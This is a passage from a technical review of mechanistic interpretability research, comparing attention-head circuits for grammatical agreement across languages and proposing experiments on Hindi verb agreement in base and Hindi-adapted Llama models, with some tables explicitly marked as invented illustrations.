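The researcher repeats the mean ablation on other decisions to see whether the damage is limited to gender. The last column shows possible results for a head that is necessary for Hindi in general.

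| Measurement (invented) | L18H7 | A head needed for Hindi in general |
|---|---|---|
| Feminine or masculine verb ending | 36% of *S* lost | 36% lost |
| है or हैं | 3% of the logit difference lost | 31% lost |
| Habitual or perfective verb | 2% of the logit difference lost | 34% lost |
| Average loss on ordinary Hindi text | rises from 2.10 to 2.11 | rises from 2.10 to 2.70 |

Both heads would pass the necessity test equally well, and only the other rows distinguish them.

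The evidence for L18H7's causal role is good, but it does not fully support the original claim. The estimated loss of 36 percent is above the required third, but the interval extends down to 29 percent, so the researcher needs to test more nouns to establish the size of the effect. The head also does not "make" the model choose the feminine verb, because after the patch *D* is barely positive on average and many individual sentences would still have the masculine form. Removing L20H3 as well lowers *S* to 2.4, so nearly half of the preference comes from components that the search has not identified.

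The claim also covers only habitual sentences. If the researcher patched L18H7 in sentences with ने, exchanging घर and छत as objects, and recovery was 0.05, the result would not contradict the claim. But it would rule out calling L18H7 the model's gender agreement head, since some other component would be carrying the object's gender to the verb.

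## Whether English circuits reappear when the same model reads another language

In a multilingual model, an attention head that controls agreement in English could do the same job in Hindi. Whether it does depends partly on what counts as "the same circuit". Researchers have compared languages in four ways:

| Measure | What the researcher compares |
|---|---|
| Rank overlap | The lists of heads with the largest patching effects in each language |
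| Map correlation | The patching effects of all heads, correlated between the two languages |
| Attention roles | Where an important head attends in each language, for example how much weight it gives the subject |
| Transfer | Whether an activation or direction from one language changes the prediction in the other |

The simplest way to compare circuits across two languages is rank overlap, which counts the heads that appear in both top-*k* lists. Two random lists of *k* heads from a model with *N* heads share *k*²/*N* heads on average, so in a model with 784 heads, two top-ten lists would share about 0.13 heads by chance. Map correlation also uses the sizes of the heads' effects. Comparing attention roles adds some information about what the heads do.

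All three compare measurements that the researcher made separately in each language, so none of them shows that the activations are interchangeable. Suppose that a head writes *s***e** in English and *s***g** in Hindi, where *s* is +1 for a plural subject and −1 for a singular one, and **e** and **g** are directions of length 1. Later neurons turn the head's output **o** into a preference for the plural Hindi verb of size *k* **g**·**o**. The head's own Hindi output for a plural subject gives a preference of *k*. Its English output, inserted into the Hindi run, gives

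$$k\,\mathbf{g}\cdot\mathbf{e} = k\cos\theta$$

where θ is the angle between the two directions. At 90 degrees the English activation does nothing in Hindi, even though the head may top both rankings, have equally large effects in both languages and attend to the subject in both. Only a transfer test can detect this.

### Subject number in English and Spanish

Ferrando and Costa-jussà ran such a test in their 2024 paper, *On the Similarity of Circuits across Languages*. Their English sentences put a relative clause between the subject and the verb. One example describes an executive that embarrassed someone and continues with "has" or "have". For the Spanish version, they had GPT-4 suggest nouns and verbs, kept only the single-token words, and built similar sentences from them.

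In Gemma 2B, patching the subject noun in early layers changed the verb. The effect reached the last position in layer 13, mostly through head L13H7. L17H4 helped, while L17H7 pushed towards the wrong verb. All three heads had the same kind of effect in Spanish.

The feed-forward network in layer 13 made the largest direct contribution to the English verb, and neuron 2069 contributed the most within that layer. This neuron promotes "are" and "were" when its activation is positive, and "is", "has" and "was" when it is negative. The sign depends on attention head L13H7, whose output has a positive dot product with the neuron's input weights after plural subjects and a negative one after singular subjects.

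To find the direction that the head uses, the researchers applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. The first component of L13H7's English outputs separated singular from plural subjects. They then added this English direction **p** to the head's output at the last position of Spanish sentences, or subtracted it:

$$\mathbf{o} \leftarrow \mathbf{o} \pm \alpha\,\mathbf{p}$$

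Adding it changed singular Spanish verbs to plural, and subtracting it did the reverse. The most likely non-verb tokens stayed mostly the same, so the intervention did not simply disrupt the prediction.

Other parts of the circuit differed. The feed-forward network in layer 17 contributed much more in Spanish, partly through neurons that the English analysis had not found. Neuron 2069 was also less consistent outside English. Its negative side, which promotes singular English verbs, also promotes the Italian plural *sembrano* ("they seem") and the Spanish plural *continúan* ("they continue"). English and Spanish therefore share the number signal more fully than they share the neurons that respond to it.

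Ferrando and Costa-jussà found heads with a similar role in Gemma 7B (L22H6) and Gemma 2 2B (L19H3). In Gemma 2 2B, the English direction fully reversed the Spanish preference only for plural subjects. All three models come from one family, and all the verbs were forms of "to be" and "to have".

L13H7 also spreads its attention broadly instead of focusing on the subject noun. In the English sentences, "that" and the verb after it received information from the subject in the middle layers, so L13H7 may read the subject's number from those words. A short Hindi sentence with no relative clause might therefore depend on a different head.

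### Person and number in 29 languages

Gidi and colleagues compared many more languages, using map correlation and attention roles. They took verb forms for 33 languages from UniMorph, a database of inflected words, and added Chinese from another source. Their prompts have the form "Conjugation of the verb speak in present tense: he", which the model should continue with "speaks". After filtering, 29 languages remained: 24 whose verbs agree with the subject in the tested forms, four whose verbs do not (Chinese, Danish, Norwegian and Swedish), and English, whose verbs show agreement only in the third person singular.

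The six models were BLOOM-7B1, Gemma-2-9B, Llama-2-7B, Llama-3.2-3B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2-7B. In each, the researchers patched every head on 50 prompts per contrast, in both directions. They scored the patches in two ways. Minimal-pair recovery is the usual recovery score, based on the logit difference. Target-logit recovery is the average rise in the score of the clean run's verb form alone:

$$M_{\text{target}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big(z^{(i)}_{\text{patched}}(y_i) - z^{(i)}_{\text{corrupted}}(y_i)\Big)$$

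where *y*<sub>i</sub> is that form in prompt *i*. A patch that raises "speak" and "speaks" equally has a positive target-logit recovery but a minimal-pair recovery of zero. The target-logit version is still useful because it works in Swedish, where "I speak" and "he speaks" have the same verb, *talar*, and there is no second form to compare.

For each language, the researchers put the absolute effects of all heads into one vector, then correlated the vectors of different languages within the same model. Among the languages with agreement, the average correlation for minimal-pair recovery was 0.59, with a standard deviation of 0.32. Because the vectors contain absolute values, a head with a recovery of +0.4 in one language and −0.4 in another counts as a match.

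Correlations were lower and more variable with target-logit recovery, but two languages with agreement were still much more similar to each other than to a language without it. Since all the languages used the same kind of prompt, the prompt alone cannot explain this similarity. In the third person singular, English shifted towards the languages with agreement, and this happened in all six models.

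#### What the study contains on Hindi

Hindi and Urdu each passed the filters in at least one model, but a single patching result under either metric was enough to count. Hindi may therefore not have contributed to every contrast, or to the minimal-pair results at all.

The table shows the average correlations for the two patching directions across all languages with agreement, next to the masculine habitual forms Hindi would use.

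| Contrast | Average correlation | Hindi forms of "go" |
|---|---|---|
| "I" and "you" | 0.69 and 0.63 | मैं जाता हूँ, तुम जाते हो |
| "I" and "he/she" | 0.60 and 0.64 | मैं जाता हूँ, वह जाता है |
| "he/she" and "they" | 0.54 and 0.56 | वह जाता है, वे जाते हैं |
| "we" and "they" | 0.52 and 0.50 | हम जाते हैं, वे जाते हैं |

If the Hindi data used these forms, only the contrast between "I" and "he/she" would meet the requirement that the two verbs differ only in their last token. "We" and "they" take the same verb, and the other two contrasts change the participle as well as the auxiliary. The Hindi result would then be about person, marked on हूँ and है, and would provide no evidence about number or gender.

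#### Noise in the maps

Noise could explain some of the difference between the groups. In Swedish, patching the pronoun changes the score of a verb form that is correct either way, so the effects may be small and the map noisy. Noisy maps correlate poorly even when the underlying circuits are identical. If ρ<sub>a</sub> and ρ<sub>b</sub> measure how well each language's map correlates with a second map from new prompts in the same language, then approximately

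$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}}\sqrt{\rho_a\,\rho_b}$$

If Spanish has a reliability of 0.9, Hindi has a reliability of 0.6, and the observed correlation is 0.55, the corrected correlation is 0.55/√(0.9 × 0.6), or about 0.75. The same problem could explain part of the shift in English, since patching should have larger effects where the verb changes. Every language the researchers kept in a given model had at least 96 prompts, so most of the data needed for a second map already exists.

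Important heads in languages with agreement gave about 29 percent of their attention to the pronoun, compared with 18 percent in languages without agreement. When a head ranked in the top 20 for two languages, its attention profiles in those languages had an average similarity of about 0.93. This score needs a baseline because each profile has only three numbers (the shares for the pronoun, the infinitive and everything else), and "everything else" gets most of the attention in every group. If the measure is cosine similarity, even the average profiles of languages with and without agreement have a similarity of 0.98.

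Gidi and colleagues also checked whether the similarity depended on training. It generally increased as a smaller BLOOM model was trained, and instruction tuning barely changed it in five pairs of base and instruction-tuned models. These checks covered 16 languages, but not Hindi.

### Shared heads that carry different signals

*Do Multilingual LLMs have specialized language heads?* (2026) directly compares English and Hindi on 500 aligned examples and reports that some heads contribute only in English, some only in Hindi and some in both. It notes that heads with no contribution in either language may respond to patterns missing from the examples. A head that appears to work only in English could likewise respond to Hindi patterns that the examples lack.

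Even when a head contributes in both languages, its inputs may differ. Franco, Rohr and colleagues examine these inputs in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*. The attention score between a position *d* and an earlier position *s* depends on the residual streams at both, **x**<sub>d</sub> and **x**<sub>s</sub>, and splits into a sum over pairs of directions:

$$\mathbf{x}_d^{\top}\,\Omega\,\mathbf{x}_s = \sum_k (\mathbf{x}_d\cdot\mathbf{u}_k)\,\sigma_k\,(\mathbf{v}_k\cdot\mathbf{x}_s)$$

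Here Ω combines the head's query and key matrices, and **u**<sub>k</sub>, **v**<sub>k</sub> and σ<sub>k</sub> come from the singular value decomposition of Ω. A "signal" is what one earlier component writes along one of these directions. The method ranks signals by their effect on the attention weight and removes them, highest first, until the weight drops below a threshold. The removed signals belong to the circuit, and the method then repeats the procedure for the heads that wrote them. This produces a circuit for each prompt from a single run of the model.

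Even within English, reversing the two names at the start of the prompt changed the signals inside GPT-2 small when it had to name the person who receives a gift. Head L9H9 copied the answer in both versions, but the signals it received at the last position had a negative cosine similarity across the two.

The researchers then wrote 800 prompts of this kind in English, Spanish, French and Portuguese. They treated each circuit as a set of connections together with the directions they use, and measured the distance between two circuits as one minus their Jaccard overlap. In the multilingual model mGPT, most of the same heads and feed-forward layers appeared in all four languages, and the circuits grouped first by the order of the names and then by language. In Gemma-2 2B, the circuits grouped by language, with no separate grouping by name order.

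Circuits differed more between languages that were further apart. In mGPT, circuit distance had a correlation of 0.83 with syntactic distance and 0.88 with genetic distance, which measures how closely languages are related by descent. In Gemma-2 2B, the correlations were 0.80 and 0.84.

These correlations are based on only six pairs of languages, drawn from four languages. Even if the pairs were independent, a 95 percent confidence interval around 0.83 would run from about 0.06 to 0.98. Three of the languages are Romance, so three pairs compare two Romance languages and the other three compare a Romance language with English. A single difference between English and the Romance languages could produce most of the correlation. Franco and colleagues call the result suggestive, and using it to predict a distance for Hindi would be risky.

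#### Multi-hop questions

A shared head can also retrieve the wrong information. Sun, Huang and colleagues, in *Bridging the Language Gap* (2026), studied questions that need two facts, such as the capital of the actress Anna Faris's country of citizenship. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct answered "Washington" in English but "Toronto" in Italian.

Attribution patching on 100 questions per language gave an estimate of each head's importance. Seven of the top ten heads were the same in English, Chinese, Japanese and Arabic, which is far above chance. Ablating the 40 most important heads reduced accuracy from 87 percent to almost zero, while ablating random heads had little effect. In the Anna Faris example, however, one shared head picked up information from neurons for "America" in English and from neurons for "Canada" in Italian. Strengthening the "America" neurons and suppressing the "Canada" ones changed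 the Italian answer to "Washington", so the model had the fact but did not use it in Italian.

Sun and colleagues also trained only the top 40 heads on 2,000 Japanese examples. Average accuracy over eight languages rose from 15.3 to 18.6 percent, with gains in every language. Training the 100 lowest-ranked heads instead still raised accuracy to 17.6 percent. About two-thirds of the improvement therefore did not depend on choosing the important heads, so the result is weaker evidence that the training repaired a shared circuit. The study did not include Hindi.

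### Transfer tests across many languages

Boguraev and colleagues tested transfer across 15 languages in four models: mGPT, Tiny Aya and two small Llama 3.2 models. Using one language, they trained a single direction in the residual stream so that swapping the activation along it between two prompts changed the model's prediction. They then repeated the swap in the other languages, using 100 new prompt pairs.

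The researchers trained directions to change the model's prediction in three constructions: verb number ("the man is", "the men are"), pronoun gender ("Mary lied because she") and questions with a displaced object. A direction trained on any of them worked significantly better in other languages than on two controls. One control applied the direction to a different construction. The other kept the sentence beginnings but paired them with unrelated words, so that "The man" and "The men" had to lead to "dog" and "run". Because each direction was trained to change the prediction, the results could reflect the interpretability illusion that Makelov and colleagues described, although this is less likely in the residual stream.

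Transfer was weaker between languages with less similar syntax, at every position and in all three constructions. Similar languages also tend to share more tokens and related words, so the study cannot separate the effect of grammar from the effect of this overlap. Transfer between languages with different scripts was still above the controls, which is encouraging for transfer between English and Hindi. The sample includes Persian, a relative of Hindi, but no Indian language.

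In *The Score Is Not the Structure*, Rahbar (2026) studied Hindi and 16 other languages. For each language, he trained a probe on the middle layer of XGLM-1.7B, a multilingual model from Meta, to distinguish correct from incorrect subject-verb agreement. He then steered the model along each probe's direction in every other language and measured how much more strongly the model preferred the correct sentence.

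On average, steering with a direction from another language strengthened this preference by 2.85 nats (units of log-probability) more than steering with random directions of the same size. It had a stronger effect than random steering in 223 of 272 ordered pairs of languages. A language's own direction gave 6.21 nats. Directions from each of the 17 languages, including Hindi, outperformed random ones on average across the other 16.

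But the Hindi probe failed in Hindi, with an accuracy of 0.375 where guessing gives 0.5. Urdu, Turkish and Arabic were also below 0.5. With about 120 Hindi test pairs, chance alone would rarely produce a figure this low, so the probe may have learned a pattern from the training sentences that predicted the wrong answer in the test sentences. A lack of training data seems an unlikely cause, since Basque had slightly fewer examples and reached 0.755. A direction that cannot identify correct Hindi agreement may strengthen the preference for correct verbs in other languages for reasons unrelated to agreement, so Rahbar's result is weak evidence that Hindi shares an agreement signal with those languages.

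The failed probes also distort the effect of distance between languages. Probe accuracy transferred less well between dissimilar languages (*r* = −0.66), but the four languages with failed probes were among the five most distant from the rest. Without them, the correlation was −0.47 and its interval included zero. The benefit of steering also seemed to decline with distance, with *p* = 0.0006 when Rahbar treated all 272 pairs as independent. But each language appears in 32 of those pairs, and when he shuffled the 17 languages instead of the pairs, *p* rose to 0.155. Gidi and colleagues' table of correlations has the same problem, because its 11,622 comparisons come from only 24 languages and six models.

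### Predictions for Hindi agreement

These results suggest that a model is more likely to use the same signals for a grammatical property across languages than the same rules for finding the noun that has it. Experiments on number, gender and object agreement in Hindi could test this.

#### Number

The English number direction should shift Hindi verbs between singular and plural. The closest Hindi counterpart to "is" and "are" is the pair है and हैं, as in लड़की यहाँ है ("the girl is here") and लड़कियाँ यहाँ हैं ("the girls are here"). A researcher could test the prediction as follows:

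1. Find the number direction from the outputs of the relevant head on English sentences, and choose its strength on other English sentences.
2. Add it at the last position of लड़की यहाँ, subtract it after लड़कियाँ यहाँ, and record the change in the score of हैं minus the score of है.
3. Repeat this with a direction found in Hindi, and with random directions of the same size.

Since the intervention changes only the last position, the singular and plural nouns can have different numbers of tokens. If Δ is the average change towards the opposite number, the result is a transfer ratio:

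$$T = \frac{\Delta_{\text{English}} - \Delta_{\text{random}}}{\Delta_{\text{Hindi}} - \Delta_{\text{random}}}$$

A value of 1 means the English direction works as well as the Hindi one. The average gains in Rahbar's study give a value of 0.46 (2.85/6.21), so a value between 0 and 1 is a reasonable prediction for Hindi. A value near 0 would count against the prediction, but only if the Hindi direction had a clear effect.

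Honorifics can show whether the head carries the noun's number or the verb's. In गुरुजी यहाँ हैं ("the guru is here"), the subject is one person but the verb is plural. If the head's output for this sentence lies on the plural side of the English direction, the head carries the verb's number. If it lies on the singular side, the head carries the noun's number, and another component must add the respectful plural.

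#### Gender

An English direction for gender should work in Hindi for people but not for things. Boguraev and colleagues found that English pronoun gender shares a direction with gender in other languages, but their sentences were about men and women with typical names. That direction may represent a person's sex, which कार ("car", feminine) and ट्रक ("truck", masculine) do not have, even though the verb agrees with their grammatical gender in कार चलती है ("the car runs") and ट्रक चलता है ("the truck runs").

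A researcher can test this by swapping the activations along the English direction between two Hindi sentences, just before the verb ending. Adding a fixed amount would work less well because it could change the verb regardless of the noun. If the direction represents only a person's sex, the activations after कार and ट्रक will be almost equal along it, and swapping them will change nothing.

Russian should be a better source than English because its past-tense verbs agree with the subject in gender, including the gender of things. The predictions are:

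| Direction learned from | Exchange between महिला and माली | Exchange between कार and ट्रक |
|---|---|---|
| English "he" and "she" | the verb changes gender | little or no change |
| Russian past-tense verbs | the verb changes gender | the verb changes gender |

If the English direction also worked for कार and ट्रक, the model would be using one representation for both a person's sex and grammatical gender. If the Russian direction failed for both pairs, the model would probably have a separate signal for Hindi verb gender.

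One head may carry both number and gender to the verb, since both come from the same noun. To check, a researcher could run sentences with masculine and feminine subjects, in the singular and the plural, and apply principal component analysis to the head's outputs. If the head carries both, one direction should separate singular from plural and another should separate masculine from feminine. Swapping the activation along one direction should then leave the other property unchanged.

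#### Object agreement

In sentences with ने, the gender signal should be the same as in sentences without it, but the model needs a different way to find the noun. One experiment would test the gender signal, and another would test how the model finds the noun.

The researcher could learn a gender direction from habitual Hindi sentences, where the verb agrees with the subject, and test it on a pair of sentences where the verb agrees with the object, राम ने छत देखी ("Ram saw the roof") and राम ने घर देखा ("Ram saw the house"). Exchanging the two sentences' activations along this direction, just before the verb endings, should swap the verb forms. If it does not, the two constructions probably use separate gender signals.

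To test how the model chooses which noun the verb agrees with, the researcher could compare सीता घर देखती है ("Sita looks at the house") with सीता ने घर देखा ("Sita saw the house"). The first verb agrees with सीता and the second with घर. Inserting the head's query from the first sentence into the second should move the head's attention from घर to सीता and raise the score of the feminine ending. If attention stays on घर, the difference may lie in the keys, or another head may handle object agreement.

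The query could change because of ने or because of the perfective verb stem that comes with it. Blocking attention from all later positions to ने would help show which one matters. If the verb then agrees with सीता, the model depends on ने to choose the noun.

The mistake Sun and colleagues found in Italian suggests how a model could fail in Hindi. If the model reuses the English route without applying the Hindi rule, it will take the gender from the subject in sentences with ने. Its errors should then occur mostly where the subject and object differ in gender, and in those errors the head should attend to the subject.

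The researcher could run the test in Urdu, which has the same rule. A query taken from a Hindi sentence should redirect attention in the corresponding Urdu sentence. The two languages are so close grammatically that a failure would first suggest a problem with the experiment, such as the model performing poorly in Urdu or the query being taken from the wrong token.

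## Comparing separately trained and Hindi-adapted models

In two separately trained models, a shared head number such as L20H18 is no evidence that the heads do the same job. An attention layer adds up the outputs of its heads, so swapping heads 18 and 3 along with their weights would not change the layer's output. Training starts from random weights, and which head learns which job is a matter of chance. *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (2024) describes a small model that researchers trained several times, changing only the random seed. The induction head was head 0 of layer 1 in one run and head 6 of that layer in another, and a third run produced two induction heads, 1 and 3.

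Two separately trained models can represent a plural subject along unrelated directions in the residual stream, so inserting an activation from one into the other would be a meaningless test.

Some methods match heads automatically. *Merging Text Transformer Models from Different Initializations* (2024) correlates the activations of every pair of heads across two models, then finds the best overall pairing. *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability* (2026) compares attention scores, which describe relations between tokens and so do not depend on a model's internal directions. Both methods need the two models to process the same text, which makes little sense when one model is English and the other is Hindi.

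The remaining option is to match components by function. *A Implies B* (2024) did this for Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B on a logic task and sorted the important heads of both models into the same four families, including heads that locate the relevant rule and heads that process the facts. The paper calls this evidence preliminary. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) points out that similar attention patterns are not enough to establish a match, because a head's function also depends on what it writes and how later components use it.

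### An English model and a Chinese model

*The Same But Different* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known comparison of separately trained models in two languages. It compares GPT-2 small, trained on English, with a distilled version of CPM that was trained on Chinese and has the same architecture and number of parameters. The models had to name the person who receives a gift, using 15 templates that ChatGPT translated into Chinese and native speakers checked. GPT-2 ranked the right name above the other name in 99.5 percent of cases, and CPM did so in 84.5 percent. The right name was CPM's top prediction in only 57.5 percent of cases.

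Path patching found largely the same algorithm in both models, with most of the roles that Wang and colleagues had described. The numbers of the heads do not match:

| Role | GPT-2 small | CPM |
|---|---|---|
| Copy the right name | L9H6, L9H9, L10H0 | L8H9, L9H10; L11H7 copies both names |
| Turn attention away from the repeated name | four S-inhibition heads | S-inhibition heads including L7H0 |
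| Lower the score of a name | L10H7 and L11H10, which lower the right name | L11H2, which lowers the repeated name |

When Zhang and colleagues ablated L7H0, CPM's name movers began to promote both names, as expected if the head has the same function as its English counterparts.

The main difference is in the last row of the table. CPM has no heads like GPT-2's negative name movers, but it has a "copy suppression" head that takes its input directly from the heads that detect the repetition and makes the wrong answer less likely. This difference may be smaller than it appears. *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (Chhabra, Zhu and Khalili, 2025) reports that later work classed GPT-2's negative name movers as a kind of copy suppression head too. If so, the two models would differ in which name the heads suppress and where their input comes from.

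This is good evidence that two language models can arrive at the same algorithm without sharing any training data. But it comes from only one pair of small models on one task, and the researchers followed the steps of the original GPT-2 analysis, which makes familiar kinds of heads easier to find than unfamiliar ones.

#### The same task in one multilingual model

Zhang and colleagues also tested BLOOM-560M, which handles both English and Chinese. They used information flow routes, a method that measures how much each head contributes to the residual stream without requiring minimal pairs. They counted how often each head's contribution passed a threshold in 50 prompts in each language.

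These frequencies had a correlation of 0.72 between the two languages. The correlation between the English name task and an unrelated English task was 0.48, which indicates that many heads are active regardless of the task. Only the amount by which 0.72 exceeds 0.48 is therefore evidence of a shared circuit. Path patching also supported a shared circuit, because most of the heads it found had the same role in English and Chinese.

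#### Past tense in English and Chinese

The unrelated task was the past tense, which English marks on the verb and Chinese does not. An English prompt such as "Now I walk. Yesterday I also" calls for "walked", while the Chinese version calls for the same verb form again. Zhang and colleagues tested 62 verbs in Qwen2-0.5B-instruct, a small English and Chinese model from Alibaba, and ablated three groups of components:

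| Ablated components | Effect in English | Effect in Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| L19H4 and L19H5 | present-tense verbs rise 83 places on average; the right verb hardly moves | the right verb rises about 5 places |
| L21H3, L21H4 and L21H13 | past-tense verbs fall 142 places | verbs fall 202 places |
| Feed-forward layers 20 to 23 | the right verb comes first in 18 percent of cases, down from 58 | 24 percent, down from 25 |

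The heads in layer 21 copy the verb in both languages. For the English past tense, the model also uses heads in layer 19, which suppress the present tense, and late feed-forward layers, which help produce the past-tense form.

However, the two tasks differ in more than language. The Chinese prompt already contains the answer, so the model only has to copy it, whereas the English task requires changing the verb's form. An English prompt that repeats the verb unchanged, such as "Now I walk. Today I also", would show whether the late feed-forward layers are specific to English or to changing a verb's form.

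#### A model trained mainly on Hindi

These results suggest that a model trained mainly on Hindi would also develop heads that detect a repeated name and heads that copy the other name. English and Chinese are unrelated languages, so the circuit seems to come from the task. But this argument depends on the gift sentences having almost the same structure in English and Chinese. Hindi word order differs, so the comparison would need to use the question form of the task in both Hindi and English.

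The study does not support any prediction about ने or object agreement, which neither English nor Chinese has. The past-tense result is more useful here, since Hindi verbs also take endings. If the components of a Hindi model have the same roles as Qwen2's do in English, ablating the late feed-forward layers should make the model produce the right verb with the wrong ending.

A suitable model is hard to find. McKay's *Sarvam AI Launches Open-Weights Sarvam-2B Model and Suite of AI Products* describes Sarvam-2B as trained from scratch. But the model covers ten Indian languages, so a match with an English circuit could not be attributed to Hindi alone.

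### How Hindi-adapted models descend from Llama

In a Hindi-adapted model, heads do have predecessors, and the first step is to find them. Singh, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Nanda Family*, describe Nanda-10B, which they built on Llama-3-8B (the name has no connection with the patching papers by Zhang and Nanda cited earlier). The base model has 32 layers and Nanda-10B has 40. The developers inserted one new layer after every four original ones. Counting from 0, base layer *l* therefore becomes layer

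$$l' = l + \lfloor l/4 \rfloor$$

where the brackets mean rounding down. Layer 20 becomes 25 and layer 30 becomes 37, while layers 4, 9, 14, 19, 24, 29, 34 and 39 are new. The successor of L20H18 is L25H18. Nanda's own L20H18 descends from L16H18, so a researcher who compared heads with the same number would be comparing the wrong ones.

Each new layer started as an identity mapping, adding zero to the residual stream. The developers then froze the original layers and trained the model on 65 billion Hindi tokens, mixed one to one with English. As long as the original layers stay frozen, L25H18 has the same weights as the base model's L20H18, so it can behave differently only if its input is different.

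The vocabulary also grew from 128,256 to 153,856 tokens, which cut the average Hindi word from 2.61 tokens to 1.19. Singh and colleagues initialized each new token's vector as a weighted average of the vectors of the five most similar old tokens.

OpenHathi is simpler to match. Sarvam AI's *OpenHathi Series* (2023) confirms that it builds on Llama-2-7B. The developers merged 16,000 new tokens into the original vocabulary of 32,000 and gave them random starting vectors. They trained the model first to translate between Hindi and English, then to predict text in which Hindi and English sentences alternate. In both phases they used low-rank adapters, which change a weight matrix *W* by adding the product of two much smaller matrices:

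$$W' = W + BA$$

Sarvam AI's OpenHathi adapts Llama to Hindi without adding layers. The model card, *OpenHathi 7B Hi v0.1 Base*, shows the model being loaded with the standard Llama code, so every attention head keeps its original layer and number.

Gala, Jayakumar and colleagues (2024) made Airavata by training OpenHathi to follow instructions in Hindi and English and averaging the weights of two saved versions. Their paper, *Airavata*, reports no further change to the vocabulary. It lists rank-16 adapters on the query, key and value matrices and the feed-forward layers, but not on the attention output matrix. A head in Airavata can therefore attend to different tokens than in OpenHathi and read different information from them, but it writes that information through the same matrix.

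| Model | Starting point | Vocabulary | Successor of base L20H18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nanda-10B | Llama-3-8B | 128,256 to 153,856 | L25H18 |
| OpenHathi | Llama-2-7B | 32,000 to 48,000 | L20H18 |
| Airavata | OpenHathi | as in OpenHathi | L20H18 |

### How further training changes a circuit

An attention head may do a different job after the model is trained further. Chhabra and colleagues showed this by fine-tuning GPT-2 small on the gift sentences and repeating the original circuit analysis. The average logit difference rose from about 3.6 to 11.6 after three passes through the 6,360 examples, and to 26.8 after 100 passes.

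Most of the increase came from heads already in the circuit. L9H9, for instance, paid less attention to the repeated name and wrote the correct name more strongly. Some backup heads also became regular name movers, including L10H10, whose direct contribution grew from 0.4 to 1.8. The researchers estimate that heads new to the circuit supplied about 19 percent of its logit difference after three passes but less than 2 percent after 100. The negative name movers also grew stronger.

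The researchers then trained the original model on sentences that named the wrong recipient, such as "Mark gave flowers to Mark" instead of to the other person. After five passes, the logit difference was −11.06. The same heads were still involved, but their effects had reversed. L9H9 now raised the score of the repeated name and lowered the score of the correct one, while the negative name movers now lowered the score of the repeated name.

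After training on another kind of wrong sentence, which ended in a random name, the S-inhibition heads turned attention away from both names, and the name movers could no longer copy. In both cases, retraining on correct sentences restored the original mechanism.

Chhabra and colleagues did not change the language or the vocabulary, so their results are only a rough guide to adaptation for Hindi. *Exploring the Translation Mechanism of Large Language Models* (2025) offers closer evidence, tracking the heads that matter for translating English into Chinese in Llama-2-7B. The importance of these heads shifted markedly after continued training on one billion tokens of text, but hardly at all after fine-tuning on translation examples. If Hindi behaves similarly, the step from Llama-2 to OpenHathi should change more heads than the step from OpenHathi to Airavata.

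Much of the base model's structure may well survive adaptation, too. *The Hidden Space of Transformer Language Adapters* (2024) found that models adapted with small inserted modules keep working in the base model's representation space and shift towards the new language only in the last layers. Nanda's added layers resemble these modules but are much larger.

### Finding the circuit in the base model and its descendant

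Searches of arXiv found no circuit analysis of a Hindi-adapted model. The nearest study, *Do Multilingual LLMs have specialized language heads?*, switched off attention heads one at a time in the last 12 layers of a multilingual model and had GPT-3.5 judge whether its answers were still correct. It did not compare a model with its predecessor. The procedure below is therefore a proposal based on methods researchers have used on other models.

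The first step is to check the layer matching. Zero ablation is unusually informative here because setting the output of a new Nanda layer to zero returns the layer to its starting state. With all eight new layers switched off and only tokens from Llama's original vocabulary in the prompt, Nanda-10B should make the same predictions as Llama-3-8B. If it does not, and the researcher has the right layers, training must have changed something else. The developers tuned the chat version on instructions after the Hindi training, so it is also worth comparing its weights directly with those of the base model.

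The comparison also requires giving both models the same tokens. The adapted model's larger vocabulary may encode जाती as one token where the base model uses several. Because that vocabulary still contains the old tokens, the researcher can use Llama's tokenizer to split the sentence for both models. The adapted model has had little training on common Hindi words split this way, so the researcher needs to check its accuracy again.

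The next step is to find the circuit for Hindi gender in each model separately, using the same minimal pairs. Testing only the successors of the heads on the base model's list would miss any new head and all eight new layers. Patching should replace each head's output before the layer combines them, as *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) does, because Llama-3 and Nanda share keys and values among groups of heads, and a patch to a value would change several heads at once.

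This step may fail for OpenHathi because its base model, Llama-2, had no meaningful amount of Hindi training, according to Sarvam AI. If Llama-2 gets the verbs wrong, it has no working Hindi circuit to compare. In that case, the researcher could find the English number circuit in Llama-2 and test whether OpenHathi uses the same heads for है and हैं. Nanda-10B and Llama-3-8B are probably the better pair for studying gender.

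### Swapping activations between the two models

Two similar circuits may still carry different signals. To test this, a researcher can run both models on the same prompt and insert an activation from one into the other, which *Weight Patching* (2026) calls cross-model activation patching. This is possible because the models share an origin and their residual streams probably still use many of the same directions. According to *KV-Cache Patching* (2026), Prakash and colleagues used this method in 2024 to show that fine-tuning improves an object-tracking circuit already present in the base model.

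Inserting one model's states into another can do more than transfer the difference between the models. In an experiment in *Represented but misread* (2026), inserting states from a fine-tuned model lowered the base model's score to −0.48, although the fine-tuned model itself scored −0.04.

A control from *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) helps here. It crosses between models twice, once with an activation from the contrasting prompt and once with an activation from the same prompt. Applied to gender, with *o* for the head's output, model A as the source and model B as the receiver, the effect is

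$$\Delta_{A\to B} = D_B\big(x_{\text{masc}};\, o \leftarrow o_A(x_{\text{fem}})\big) - D_B\big(x_{\text{masc}};\, o \leftarrow o_A(x_{\text{masc}})\big)$$

Both terms include the disruption from crossing between models, so much of it cancels. The remainder measures how far model A's gender signal moves model B towards the feminine verb.

There are four combinations of source and receiver. The invented values below show how they could distinguish two explanations for a stronger effect in Nanda:

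| Head output from | Inserted into | Δ if the head's signal changed | Δ if later layers changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, L20H18 | Llama-3-8B | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Llama-3-8B, L20H18 | Nanda-10B | 0.7 | 1.9 |
| Nanda-10B, L25H18 | Llama-3-8B | 1.8 | 0.7 |
| Nanda-10B, L25H18 | Nanda-10B | 2.1 | 2.1 |

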